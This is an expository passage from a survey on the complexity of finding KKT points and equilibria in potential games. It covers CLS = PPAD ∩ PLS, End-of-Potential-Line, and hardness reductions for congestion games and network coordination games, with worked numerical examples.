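Heights at neighbouring grid points are whole numbers, so d is at least 1 if the function falls, and the slope is at most −1/2. The other cases are harder. The construction has 101 kinds of small square, and the first version of the proof used a computer program to check them by deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions has a solution. A later version adds a proof by hand, which uses symmetries to reduce the squares to four groups. Both show that every 0.01-KKT point is close to a solution of one of the two instances.

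Shrinking the picture to the unit square keeps the slopes the same but makes them change over much shorter distances. The Lipschitz constant becomes 2^(2n+2m+26), which is about 275 billion for the two small examples. Dividing f by this constant gives a function that changes slowly, but the required precision then tightens from 0.01 to about 4 · 10^(−14), and it shrinks exponentially as the instances grow.

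Any hardness proof must use a very small ε unless the problem is easy. Gradient descent on [0, 1]^k finds an ε-KKT point after at most 16√k · L²/ε² steps, because each step before that lowers f by a fixed amount. For a fixed L, this bound is too large to be useful only when ε is very small, as with improving moves in a game. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the need for high precision, whereas finding a fixed point of a general continuous map is PPAD-hard in high dimensions even when the error is only polynomially small.

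Two dimensions are also the fewest possible. In one dimension, if neither end of the interval is a KKT point, f falls as we enter the interval from either end. The slope therefore changes sign somewhere inside, and we can repeatedly halve the interval, keeping a half that contains a sign change. Each extra bit of precision takes only one more step. We can turn a two-dimensional problem into one with more dimensions by adding coordinates that have no effect. The proof shows that the versions of CLS with two or more dimensions are all equal. Before it, nobody knew whether those with more dimensions were harder.

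### What the theorem changed

"Solve either" reduces to finding a KKT point on the unit square, which reduces to gradient descent and then to Continuous Localopt. Since Continuous Localopt is in both PPAD and PLS, it follows that

CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

This disproved Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's conjecture. It also gave the intersection a natural description as the class of problems that gradient descent on a bounded region can solve given unlimited steps.

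To place a problem in CLS, researchers used to need a single continuous map that improves a continuous potential. Now it is enough to prove membership in PPAD and in PLS separately, even if the two proofs have nothing in common. One example is the problem of finding a fixed point of an order-preserving function, where Tarski's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. Researchers knew that this problem was in both PPAD and PLS but had not been able to place it in CLS.

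Proofs of hardness became easier too. A reduction to a potential game can now start from a function to be minimised and try to copy it into the game's potential. A reduction from "solve either" would have to build both a graph and a local search into the game. Babichenko and Rubinstein soon used the new starting point for congestion games, and Anagnostides and colleagues later started from finding KKT points of quadratic polynomials, which had also turned out to be complete. Outside games, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) uses the method to prove hardness for a problem where one variable is chosen to minimise a function and another to maximise it, and mentions an application to finding points where the electrostatic forces of a set of charges cancel.

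The result requires a bounded region. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that finding a point with nearly zero slope is PLS-complete when the search is over the whole plane. The potential argument still works there, but the argument for membership in PPAD fails because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to an unbounded region.

Accepting saddle points is just as important. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* that finding a KKT point where f does not curve downwards in any direction is PLS-complete, even on the unit square and even if all KKT points are well away from the boundary. Therefore, unless PPAD contains PLS, no efficiently computable continuous map can have only such points as its approximate fixed points.

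In their one-dimensional example, the function (x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. A rule that always moves downhill takes points just left of 0 further left and points just right of it further right. If the rule is continuous, it must therefore leave 0 where it is, although 0 is not an acceptable answer. Moving every point halfway towards 1 would avoid this, but it would take the minimum at −1 uphill to 0.

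For games, the analogous restriction would exclude mixed equilibria that are saddle points of the potential. A continuous method can't simply move away from these points, which is consistent with the gap in complexity between finding a pure equilibrium and finding a mixed one.

### End-of-Potential-Line

*Unique End of Potential Line* (2018) merges the standard problems for PPAD and PLS into a discrete problem, End-of-Potential-Line, which gave another candidate for a smaller class. The problem adds a third circuit to End-of-Line. This circuit gives every node a whole number, its potential, which should increase along every edge. The task is to find an end of a path other than the known source, or an edge along which the potential doesn't increase.

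The path from 0 to 5 to 2 to 7 could have potentials 1, 2, 3 and 4. The cycle between 3 and 6 has no valid potentials, so either of its two edges might now provide a solution. Here the potential measures progress along the path itself, whereas in "solve either" the path and the potential belong to unrelated instances.

End-of-Potential-Line is in CLS, as Hubáček and Yogev had shown for a closely related version. Fearnley and colleagues conjectured that it is not complete for CLS. Göös, Hollender and colleagues tried for nine months to prove this in the black-box model, but eventually proved the opposite, that End-of-Potential-Line is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS (*Further Collapses in TFNP*, 2022).

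Their proof turns a local search into a set of paths. The first difficulty is that many candidates may improve to the same one, while a node in End-of-Potential-Line can have only one predecessor. Copying each candidate once for every possible predecessor keeps the edges separate. But all copies of a candidate must continue to the same next candidate, so the number of paths would grow at every step unless some merged.

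We can use the PPAD instance to hide these mergers. Any End-of-Line instance can be rewritten as a pair of circuits that are supposed to match K + 1 objects one to one with K objects. The matching must fail for some object, and finding that object solves the instance. Göös and colleagues use these circuits to connect K + 1 incoming paths to K outgoing ones, which removes one path, and repeat the step until few enough remain. A path that ends inside one of these connections gives a fault in the matching, and a path that ends elsewhere gives a solution to the local search.

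The copying also creates new starts of paths, which End-of-Potential-Line accepts as solutions even though they don't help solve the original problem. To remove them, Göös and colleagues add a mirror image of the graph with its edges reversed. Each unwanted start becomes an end in the mirror image, and an edge from that end to the original start removes both. Doing the same for the known source would leave the graph without a known source, so they make K copies of the graph and its mirror image and add one new source. The new source and the K mirrored sources make K + 1 nodes that need outgoing edges, and they use the false matching again to connect these to the K original sources.

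Together with the earlier proof that End-of-Potential-Line is in CLS, this gives a second proof that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS, whose main step needs no landscape or interpolation. Some later work, such as *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (2022), defines CLS directly through End-of-Potential-Line. It is still open whether End-of-Potential-Line stays equally hard when the graph has only one path.

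## Congestion games: the first hardness proof for mixed equilibria

The landscape on the unit square gives a hard optimisation problem, but not a game. To prove that mixed equilibria are hard to find, we have to build a potential game from whose equilibria we can recover the landscape's KKT points. Babichenko and Rubinstein did this for congestion games soon after the landscape construction appeared.

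### Equilibria as KKT points

Let U(x) be the expected common payoff of an identical-interest game when the players use mixed strategies x = (x_1, …, x_n). Each term of U is a payoff times one probability from each player, so U is multilinear (linear in each player's strategy when the others are fixed). Its partial derivative with respect to x_i(a) is U(a, x_−i), the expected payoff when player i plays action a with certainty.

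A player's probabilities must add up to 1, so the only way to change a strategy is to shift probability between actions. If player i shifts an amount t from action b to action a, U changes by

t · (U(a, x_−i) − U(b, x_−i)).

At a KKT point for maximising U, no such shift raises U. Every action a player uses therefore has the highest expected payoff available to that player, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Simultaneous shifts by several players add no further conditions, because to first order the total change is the sum of the separate changes. The same argument works for any potential game if we replace U with the expected potential.

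This is why the three equilibria of the two-player game in the introduction were also the KKT points of its expected payoff, 3pq − p − q + 1. The slope in p is 3q − 1, which is the first player's payoff from A (2q) minus the payoff from B (1 − q). At the profile (A, B), where p = 1 and q = 0, this slope is −1. Lowering p to 0 would raise the function by 1, which is also what the first player gains by switching to B, so (A, B) is neither a KKT point nor an equilibrium.

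This turns any identical-interest game into an optimisation problem, but a hardness proof has to turn an optimisation problem into a game. The function to be optimised is an arbitrary smooth function φ on the square, computed by a circuit, and it can have exponentially many valleys and ridges. Two players with two actions each are not enough to represent it, because their common payoff has the form a + bp + cq + dpq, and we can find the KKT points of such a function by hand. The game therefore needs many players, who together choose a point of the square and compute φ there.

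### Making mixed strategies behave like points

Suppose first that two players could choose any numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, and that both received φ(x_1, x_2). (We maximise φ here, which is the same as minimising −φ.) At a pure equilibrium, neither player could raise φ by changing their own coordinate, so (x_1, x_2) would be a KKT point.

A mixed equilibrium need not correspond to a KKT point. Suppose φ = (x_1 − x_2)² + x_1/2 and each player chooses only 0 or 1, the first choosing 1 with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4. Both players are indifferent between 0 and 1, and anything in between is worse, so this is an equilibrium. The average choice is (1/2, 3/4), where the slope of φ in x_2 is 1/2, so it isn't a KKT point.

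Babichenko and Rubinstein deal with this by adding a second pair of players, who choose a point y, and giving everyone the payoff

−‖x − y‖² + εφ(x)

for a very small ε. Mostly, the two pairs try to imitate each other. If X and Y are independent random numbers, the expected value of (X − Y)² is

(E[X] − E[Y])² + Var[X] + Var[Y],

so randomising over distant points is costly, and the best reply to a mixed strategy lies close to its average. In equilibrium, all the points that the players use lie close together, in a region where the slope of φ hardly changes.

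If that slope isn't zero, the players keep moving. In one dimension, with φ(x) = x and ε = 0.01, the best reply to y = 0.3 is x = 0.305. The best reply to that is y = 0.305, then x moves to 0.31, and so on up to 1. The gain from a step is proportional to its length, while the imitation loss is proportional to the square of its length, so the gain exceeds the loss when the step is small enough. The idea comes from Babichenko and Rubinstein's companion paper on how much players must communicate to find an equilibrium.

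### Writing coordinates in bits

A player in a finite game can't choose an arbitrary real number, and a fine enough grid would give each player exponentially many actions. Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore represent each number with a team of K players, each of whom chooses one of its binary digits.

This creates a new kind of bad equilibrium. Suppose a team with four digits is at 0111, or 7/16, and should move to 1000, or 8/16. All four players would have to switch at once. A single switch leads to 15/16, 3/16, 5/16 or 6/16, all further from the target than 7/16, so nobody moves. Babichenko and Rubinstein report trying Gray codes, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit, but then the last player can't tell which way to move without knowing all the other digits.

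They solve this by giving each team a veto player, who can overrule all digits from some position onwards and replace them with one of six patterns, such as 1000…0 or 0111…1. The veto player alone can then move the team from 0111 to 1000. One tiny payoff rewards overruled players for matching the digits that replaced theirs, and another rewards the veto player for overruling fewer digits. Once the players' own digits match the replacements, the veto player stops overruling them.

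The veto player also stops players from randomising over important digits. Suppose every player in a team chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, as in the half-and-half equilibrium of the Max-Cut game, and the team's target averages 1/2. The team's number is then spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of about 1/12. The veto player can fix the number at 1/2 by imposing 1000…0 from the first digit. This removes the loss due to the variance, so the half-and-half profile is not an equilibrium here.

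### Computing the function inside the game

The payoffs still contain φ(x), which only a circuit can compute. Babichenko and Rubinstein add a player for every wire of the circuit, and everyone's payoff falls if that player's bit doesn't match the correct output of the gate. The penalty shrinks with depth, as in their approach to two-way influence described earlier. A mistake at depth d lowers payoffs by 2^(−2d) times a common factor, a quarter of the penalty at depth d − 1. Each wire feeds at most two gates, so the penalties a player could avoid there by choosing the wrong bit add up to at most half the penalty for the wrong bit itself.

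If the x-team moves uphill, the payoff doesn't rise until the circuit players have recomputed φ. Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore have the circuit also compute the slope of φ, and they add a payoff proportional to y_j times the slope in coordinate j. The y-team then gains immediately by moving uphill, and the x-team follows because it imitates y.

But following y may require changing the circuit's input. Suppose the circuit reads the first three binary digits of x, so every x from 2/8 up to but not including 3/8 gives the input 010. When x reaches 3/8, the input should become 011, but the players at the circuit's input still show 010. The penalty for this mismatch is far larger than the loss from lagging slightly behind y, so the team stops just below 3/8, even if φ keeps rising beyond it.

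To handle such borders, Babichenko and Rubinstein use three x-teams for each coordinate. One tries to match y, one a point slightly below y and one a point slightly above. The shifts are small compared with the distance between borders, but large enough that a border affects at most one of the three teams at a time. Combining the teams for the two coordinates gives nine copies of the point x, each with its own circuit. Another player, the guide, chooses one copy, whose circuit gets full weight while the others get almost none.

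Here is how the teams cross the border at 3/8 when φ rises in that direction:

1. The team with the upward shift reaches the border first and stops, while the other two keep following y.
2. The guide now prefers a copy without the stuck team, because the imitation there is better and the computed value of φ is the same.
3. With its circuits almost weightless, the stuck team crosses the border to imitate its target more closely. The input players change to 011, and the circuits compute φ at 3/8.
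4. This value is higher, so the guide switches to a copy that uses the team that has crossed. The other two teams can then cross in the same way.

The common payoff combines all these incentives, with weights that differ by large factors.

| Part of the payoff | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | x-teams close to their shifted targets | 1 |
| Circuit | correct bits, mainly in the guide's chosen copy | ε_C |
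| Potential | a guide's choice with a high computed φ | ε_P |
| Slope | a y-team that moves uphill | ε_G |
| Tidying up | overruled players who match the veto, and short vetoes | ε_T |

Here ε_C ≫ ε_P ≫ ε_G ≫ ε_T. All the weights have polynomially many digits, so the game's description stays short.

### Decoding every equilibrium

The uphill walk is the idea behind the game's construction, but it doesn't prove hardness, because a solver may return any equilibrium. That equilibrium might be one that no walk would reach, and many players might randomise in it.

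Babichenko and Rubinstein prove step by step that the important players don't randomise. A digit player who randomises is indifferent between 0 and 1, so the target must lie about halfway between the two numbers these choices produce. One of the veto player's patterns would then bring the team closer to the target, so the veto player would step in. Away from the borders, this argument fixes the digits one at a time, starting with the most significant.

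In each coordinate, at least two of the three teams are away from the borders, so at least four of the nine copies have reliable inputs and correct circuits. The guide never chooses a copy that does noticeably worse than these. The digits that feed a chosen copy's circuit are therefore almost certain, and each input player's only best reply is to match the likelier value. The guide may still randomise between equally good copies, but each of these has a definite grid point as its input.

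It remains to show that the slope at this point is nearly zero. Consider one coordinate away from the edge of the square. Let x̂ be the weighted average of the x-teams' positions after undoing their shifts, and let Δ be the expected computed slope. (The circuit uses the difference in φ between neighbouring grid points.) The imitation and slope parts of the y-team's payoff amount to

−10(y − x̂)² + ε_G · y · Δ,

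apart from terms that the y-team can't affect. The factor 10 comes from the nine copies, with the chosen one counted twice. The y-team's best choice is y = x̂ + ε_G · Δ/20. But if all three x-teams match their targets, x̂ equals y, so Δ must be 0, up to a tiny rounding error.

Now suppose that the slope isn't small and that one x-team misses its target. The same calculation, with that team's error included, shows that the team lags behind in the uphill direction. The other teams are then in the same grid cell or further uphill, so replacing the lagging team gives the guide a copy with better imitation, no more circuit errors and a value of φ at least as high. The guide therefore never chooses a copy with the lagging team, which leaves that team free to ignore its circuits and match its target. So no team lags, and the slope must be small.

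The decoder takes any copy that the guide chooses with positive probability and reads the grid point from the input players of that copy's circuit. It then stretches the grid slightly so that the last grid point lands on 1. The result is an approximate KKT point of φ. A separate argument covers targets beyond the edge of the square. The proof still works if the equilibrium has a small enough error, so finding an ε-equilibrium is also hard when ε is exponentially small.

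### From groups of five to congestion games

The game has many players, but each part of the payoff depends on only a few of them. Babichenko and Rubinstein call a game c-polytensor if each player's payoff is a sum of local payoffs that each depend on the actions of at most c players. In an identical-interest polytensor game, everyone in a local group receives the same local payoff. When c = 2, these are the network coordination games.

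When a player deviates, only the payoffs of that player's groups change. Each player therefore has the same incentives whether they receive their own groups' payoffs or the total over all groups, so the total is a potential. For constant c, the size of the description is polynomial in the number of players and actions. With 50 players, two actions each and c = 5, there are 2,118,760 groups of five, each with 32 numbers. That makes about 68 million numbers, far fewer than in the full payoff table.

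The construction needs c = 5 because of the imitation payoff. Expanding (x − y)² produces products of a digit of x and a digit of y. Each digit depends on a digit player and a veto player, so each product involves four players. The guide is the fifth, because its choice affects the product's weight.

Any such game becomes a congestion game if we create one resource for every local group and every combination of its members' actions. A player who chooses action a uses every resource whose label assigns a to that player. All members of a group therefore use the same resource only when its label matches their actions. Babichenko and Rubinstein let a resource give its users the local payoff when every member of the group uses it, and zero otherwise. To use delays instead of payoffs, we can subtract each local payoff from the largest one in its group and make the difference the resource's delay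 when every member uses it, with zero delay otherwise.

For the two-player game with payoffs of 2 and 1, this gives four resources.

| Resource | Who can use it | Delay, one user | Delay, two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | first player with A, second with A | 0 | 0 |
| AB | first player with A, second with B | 0 | 2 |
| BA | first player with B, second with A | 0 | 2 |
| BB | first player with B, second with B | 0 | 1 |

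If both players choose B, the first takes BA and BB and the second takes AB and BB. They share only BB, so each has a delay of 1. At every profile, each player's delay is 2 minus their original payoff, so the two games have the same equilibria, including the mixed one. For constant c, the number of resources is polynomial, and we can list every player's strategies explicitly.

This and the known membership in both classes prove the main theorem. Finding a possibly mixed ε-equilibrium, with ε given in the input, is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS both in congestion games with explicitly listed strategies and in identical-interest 5-polytensor games. Unlike the complete problems known before, neither problem takes a circuit as input.

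### Polynomials of degree five and CCLS

The expected payoff of the polytensor game is an explicit polynomial in which each term multiplies at most five probabilities. Its KKT points are the equilibria, but only if each player's probabilities add up to 1. Babichenko and Rubinstein remove this constraint by letting the variables range freely over a box and subtracting a penalty:

U(x) − C · Σ_i (s_i − 1)²,

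where s_i is the sum of player i's variables. The penalty changes the slopes of all of player i's actions by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which action is best. If C is large enough, each s_i is close to 1 at every KKT point, and dividing player i's variables by s_i gives an approximate equilibrium.

For example, in the two-player game with C = 10, one KKT point gives each player the values 10/29 for A and 20/29 for B. Dividing these by their sum, 30/29, gives the mixed equilibrium with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The reduction shows that finding an approximate KKT point over a box is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS even for degree-five polynomials written out term by term.

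Each term of these polynomials is also concave in each variable separately, because it is either linear in that variable or a negative multiple of its square. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had defined a subclass of CLS, called CCLS, for potentials that are convex in each component when minimising, or concave in each component when maximising. In Babichenko and Rubinstein's version, a solution is either a point where moving any one coordinate a fraction δ of the way towards 0 or 1 raises the function by at most ε, or evidence that the function violates one of the assumptions.

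If a function is concave in all its variables jointly, every KKT point is a global maximum, and efficient algorithms can find one to high precision. Concavity in each variable separately is much weaker. The function 3pq − p − q + 1 is linear in p and linear in q, yet it has a saddle point and two separate local maxima. Babichenko and Rubinstein's reduction shows that this weaker property doesn't make the search any easier in general:

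CCLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

### Pairs of players and paths in a network

The theorem left the complexity of two natural families of games open. One is network coordination games, in which players interact only in pairs. The proof uses groups of five, and Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, explain why the same construction can't be trimmed to use only pairs. The guide has to switch interactions between other players on and off, so even an interaction between two players involves the guide as a third.

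They found another way to lower the degree of the polynomial from five to two, the lowest possible for a hardness result, since finding a KKT point of a linear function is easy. Their polynomial simulates a gate that computes x_3 = x_1 + x_2 by penalising (x_3 − x_1 − x_2)². This doesn't carry over to games, because the penalty contains the square of x_3, while the expected payoff of a game is linear in each player's own probabilities. Babichenko and Rubinstein's imitation payoff also contains squares, but of the numbers that the teams actually choose, so its expected value is still linear in each player's probabilities.

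The squared terms also matter when the coefficients are small. Deligkas and Fasoulakis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, show that the quadratic problem remains complete even when the coefficients are written in unary (k symbols for the number k). Without squared terms, the unary version has a polynomial-time algorithm.

The other open family was network congestion games, where every strategy must be a path from a player's start to their destination. The resource sets in the conversion above needn't form paths, and players in a network might combine pieces of the intended paths into new routes, as in the proofs for pure equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues settled both families in 2026 by starting from the quadratic problem and removing its squares.

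## Games between pairs and routing on networks

In a network coordination game with two actions per player, the expected potential is a bilinear polynomial, in which each term multiplies at most two different players' probabilities and none contains a square. The hardness proof for these games starts from Fearnley and colleagues' problem of finding a KKT point, over the box [0, 1]^m, of a quadratic polynomial that may contain squares.

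### From degree five to degree two

The quadratic polynomial has a variable for every gate of a circuit, and later gates have much smaller weights, as in Babichenko and Rubinstein's game. That game needs extra players to compute the slope of the function, but in the polynomial the slope appears automatically in the gates' small errors.

Take a circuit with the two gates x_3 = x_1 + x_2 and x_4 = −2x_3. Its output is f = −2(x_1 + x_2), which we want to minimise. For a small number δ, the polynomial is

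(x_3 − x_1 − x_2)² + δ(x_4 + 2x_3)² + δ²x_4.

The last term favors a low output. Suppose for now that only x_1 and x_2 have to stay between 0 and 1. The slope in x_4 is 0 when x_4 = −2x_3 − δ/2, so the second gate is off by δ/2. That error shifts x_3 to x_1 + x_2 + δ². The slope in x_1 is then −2(x_3 − x_1 − x_2) = −2δ², which is δ² times the slope of f, and the same holds for x_2. Each gate passes its error back to its inputs in the proportions given by the chain rule, which is also how backpropagation computes gradients in machine learning. The only KKT point here has x_1 = x_2 = 1, as does the only KKT point of f.

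A circuit with only linear gates computes a linear function, whose KKT points are easy to find. A gate that multiplies two variables would need a penalty of degree four. Fearnley and colleagues instead get nonlinearity from the bounds on the variables. If x_3 must stay between 0 and 1, the penalty (x_3 − x_1 − x_2)² makes it equal to x_1 + x_2, capped at 1. Two extra variables per gate absorb any excess over the cap, so a capped gate passes no error back to its inputs.

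These gates can still send back a wrong slope. For example, the circuit T(2x)/2 + T(x − 1/2), where T(v) is v clipped to [0, 1], computes x, which has slope 1 everywhere. But at x = 1/2 both gates are at a limit, and if both send back slope 0, this point looks like a KKT point. In general, the polynomial reproduces an average of the slopes of slightly perturbed versions of the circuit. The circuit therefore has to compute a function that gains no new KKT points when its gates are slightly off.

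Fearnley and colleagues build such a function from small hills with nearly flat tops and steep sides, one around each point of a fine grid. The function's value at each point is the height of the highest hill there. Each top matches the original function's height at its centre but has only half its slope. Suppose the original function is f(x) = x and the tops are 1 wide, with centres at the whole numbers. With the full slope, the tops around 0 and 1 would meet at height 1/2. If an error lowered the second top slightly, part of the first hill's steep right side would rise above it, creating a false peak. With half the slope, the first top ends at height 1/4 and the second begins at 3/4, so the first hill's steep right side stays below the second hill even if both heights are slightly wrong.

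The result covers exact KKT points. The gradient of a quadratic polynomial is linear, so some KKT point has rational coordinates of manageable length, and an algorithm can turn a sufficiently accurate approximate KKT point into an exact one. For polynomials of degree three or higher, exact KKT points may be irrational, as may Nash equilibria in games with three or more players.

### Two copies of every variable

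Anagnostides and colleagues reduce the quadratic problem to the bilinear one. Let the quadratic polynomial be

p(z) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j Q_ij z_i z_j + Σ_i c_i z_i,

with Q_ij = Q_ji. We want to minimise it over [0, 1]^m. Its slope in z_i is F_i(z) = Σ_j Q_ij z_j + c_i. Multiplying p by a positive number doesn't change its KKT points, so we can assume that every Q_ii lies between −1 and 1.

An obvious way to remove the squares is to make two copies x and y of z and replace z_i² with x_i y_i. This gives

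P(x, y) = Σ_i Q_ii x_i y_i + ½ Σ_{i<j} Q_ij (x_i + y_i)(x_j + y_j) + Σ_i c_i (x_i + y_i),

which equals 2p(z) when x = y = z. The difficulty is that the copies may disagree.

The polynomial p(z) = z²/2 − z/4 has slope z − 1/4, so its only KKT point is 1/4. The version with two copies is xy − (x + y)/4, which has KKT points at (1/4, 1/4), (0, 1) and (1, 0). At (0, 1) the slope in x is 3/4, but x can't decrease, and the slope in y is −1/4, but y can't increase. Averaging the copies there gives 1/2, which is not a KKT point of p.

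In general, let d_i = x_i − y_i. The slope of P in x_i minus its slope in y_i is −Q_ii d_i. So if Q_ii is positive, gradient descent widens any gap between the copies.

No choice of P could avoid the problem entirely. A bilinear polynomial is linear in each variable, so starting from a minimum we can move the variables to 0 or 1 one at a time without increasing the polynomial's value. Every bilinear polynomial therefore has a KKT point at a corner of the box, just as every potential game has a pure equilibrium, but the example p has none there. If a solver returns a corner, the copies can't both equal 1/4, and the decoder has to recover the solution another way.

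### Reading a solution from a corner

The second source is a discrete local search for a KKT point of p. Divide each side of the box into M equal steps of length δ = 1/M, where M = 2^k − 1, so that k bits describe a coordinate. Two grid points are neighbours if they differ by one step in one coordinate. If no neighbour of z has a lower value of p, then a step up in coordinate i gives

0 ≤ p(z + δe_i) − p(z) = δF_i(z) + δ²Q_ii/2,

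where e_i is the unit vector in direction i. Since Q_ii is at most 1, F_i(z) is at least −δ/2. A step down shows in the same way that F_i(z) is at most δ/2. At the edge of the box only one of the two steps is possible, and only one of the two bounds is needed. So z is an approximate KKT point, and if the grid is fine enough, the decoder can turn it into an exact one.

In the example with k = 2, the grid points 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have the values 0, −1/36, 1/18 and 1/4. The local optimum is 1/3, where the slope is 1/12. Since 1/3 is inside the interval, the decoder solves for a point with slope 0, which is 1/4.

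This search is a PLS problem, and local Max-Cut is PLS-complete. We can therefore construct a weighted graph in which every locally optimal cut decodes to a KKT point of p. Let b_1, …, b_n be bits that say on which side each vertex lies, and let h(b) be minus the weight of the cut. An edge of weight v between vertices q and r contributes −v(b_q + b_r − 2b_q b_r), so h has the form

h(b) = Σ_q β_q b_q + Σ_{q<r} w_qr b_q b_r

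with whole-number coefficients. A step from 1/3 to 2/3 changes the code from 01 to 10, which is the kind of double switch for which Babichenko and Rubinstein introduced veto players. Here the existing reduction to Max-Cut takes care of it.

The function h is also bilinear, and each of its KKT points at a corner gives a solution. But the point where every bit is 1/2 is also a KKT point of h and gives no information about p, so h is useful only at corners. The two copies are useful only when they agree. Anagnostides and colleagues combine the two functions so that every KKT point falls under one of these two cases.

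This resembles the landscape of valleys and ridges, where each KKT point gives a solution to one of two instances. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) also uses two-way decoding to prove that finding local min-max points over a box is PPAD-hard.

### Control variables

The combined function has a block of variables for each bit q of h. Block q contains two copies, x_q and y_q, of the m variables of p, and two controls, s_q and s_q′, between 0 and 1. We write z_q for the average of the copies, d_q for their difference x_q − y_q, Δ_q for the sum of the m entries of d_q, and s̄_q for the average of the controls.

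The average s̄_q stands for bit q, but h receives a slightly shifted value,

b̃_q = s̄_q − τΔ_q,

where τ = 1/(4mW) and W is 1 plus the largest value of Σ_r |w_qr| over all q. The shift is never larger than 1/(4W), because Δ_q lies between −m and m. It links h to the disagreement between the copies.

The copies also need a correction that pulls them together:

P̂(x, y) = P(x, y) − Σ_{i<j} d_i d_j.

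The slope of P̂ in x_i minus its slope in y_i is (2 − Q_ii)d_i − 2Σ_j d_j. The first term now has the right sign, since 2 − Q_ii is at least 1. The controls will have to cancel the second term.

The full function, which we want to minimise, is

Φ = h(b̃) + Σ_q [(τ²/4) P̂(x_q, y_q) + (τ/4) s̄_q Δ_q − (1/8) s_q s_q′].

It contains no squares, because each product in h combines values from different blocks and each product in the other terms combines two different variables.

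Let h_q(b̃) = β_q + Σ_{r≠q} w_qr b̃_r be the slope of h in bit q, and define the residual

R_q = h_q(b̃) − b̃_q/4.

The slopes of Φ are then

∂Φ/∂x_{q,i} = (τ²/4)[F_i(z_q) + (1 − Q_ii/2)d_{q,i}] − τR_q,

∂Φ/∂y_{q,i} = (τ²/4)[F_i(z_q) − (1 − Q_ii/2)d_{q,i}] + τR_q,

∂Φ/∂s_q = R_q/2 + (s_q − s_q′)/16,

∂Φ/∂s_q′ = R_q/2 − (s_q − s_q′)/16.

We can check the first line term by term. Raising x_{q,i} lowers b̃_q at rate τ, so h contributes −τh_q(b̃). The part with P̂ contributes (τ²/4)[F_i(z_q) + (1 − Q_ii/2)d_{q,i} − Δ_q], and the part with s̄_qΔ_q contributes (τ/4)s̄_q. The terms −(τ²/4)Δ_q and (τ/4)s̄_q add up to (τ/4)b̃_q, which combines with −τh_q(b̃) to give −τR_q. The residual R_q, which also appears in the slopes of the controls, therefore absorbs the unwanted sum.

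### Every KKT point gives a solution

At a KKT point, a variable above 0 has a slope of at most 0, and a variable below 1 has a slope of at least 0. Therefore, the two controls of a block are always equal. If s_q were larger than s_q′, then s_q would be above 0 and s_q′ below 1, so the slope in s_q minus the slope in s_q′ would be at most 0. But this difference is (s_q − s_q′)/8, which would be positive. The same argument with the roles exchanged rules out s_q < s_q′.

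**A control is fractional.** Suppose the controls of block q lie strictly between 0 and 1. Their slopes must be 0, and since they are equal, R_q = 0, so the slopes of the copies contain only the terms with τ²/4.

If d_{q,i} were positive, x_{q,i} would be above 0 and y_{q,i} below 1, so the slope in x_{q,i} minus the slope in y_{q,i} would be at most 0. But this difference in slopes is (τ²/2)(1 − Q_ii/2)d_{q,i}, which is positive because Q_ii is at most 1. A negative d_{q,i} leads to the same contradiction, so the copies agree. Both slopes are then (τ²/4)F_i(z_q), a positive multiple of the slope of p, so z_q is a KKT point of p.

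**All controls are 0 or 1.** The controls form a bit string b, and we must show that flipping any single bit can't lower h. Each b̃_r is within 1/(4W) of b_r, so h_q(b̃) is within 1/4 of h_q(b). Since |b̃_q/4| is at most 5/16, the residual R_q differs from h_q(b) by at most 1/4 + 5/16 = 9/16.

If b_q = 0, the slope R_q/2 of the controls is at least 0, so h_q(b) is at least −9/16. Since h has integer coefficients and b consists of bits, h_q(b) is an integer, so it is at least 0. Flipping b_q to 1 changes h by h_q(b), so it doesn't lower h. If b_q = 1, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that flipping b_q to 0 doesn't lower h. So b is a locally optimal cut, from which the decoder obtains a KKT point of p.

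The decoder therefore first looks for a fractional control. If it finds one, it returns the copies from that block. Otherwise, it decodes the cut.

An example is p(z) = z²/2 − z/4. The actual graph for this p would have many vertices, but a single edge of weight 1 is enough to show how the controls work. For this edge, h(b) = −b_1 − b_2 + 2b_1b_2, W = 3 and τ = 1/12. There are two blocks of four variables, and Φ has three KKT points.

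| Controls, block 1 | Controls, block 2 | Copies (x, y), block 1 | Copies (x, y), block 2 | R_1 | R_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 | 4/7 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 19/16 | −23/16 |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −23/16 | 19/16 |

The first row shows the half-and-half point, which has moved from 1/2 to 4/7 and now has the solution 1/4 in both blocks. In the other rows, the residuals push the copies to opposite ends, where they give no information about p, but the controls give a locally optimal cut.

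If a solver returns a corner, it has found a locally optimal cut, which is enough to solve p. This doesn't make the bilinear problem PLS-hard, because the solver may return a fractional point instead.

### From a polynomial to a game between pairs

To turn a bilinear polynomial into a network coordination game, we make each variable a player with actions 0 and 1, and the player's probability of choosing 1 is the value of the variable. For a term w·z_i z_j, players i and j each receive −w if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. We add one extra player to handle all the linear terms. For a term β_i z_i, player i and the extra player each receive −β_i when player i chooses 1, whatever the extra player does. Player i's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 is then minus the slope of the polynomial in z_i, so the equilibrium conditions are exactly the KKT conditions. We can shift and rescale all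 payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the equilibria.

For example, the polynomial xy − (x + y)/4 gives a game in which two players each earn 1/4 for choosing 1 but lose 1 if both choose it. The game has two pure equilibria, where exactly one of them chooses 1, and a mixed equilibrium, where each chooses 1 with probability 1/4. The extra player's choice affects nobody.

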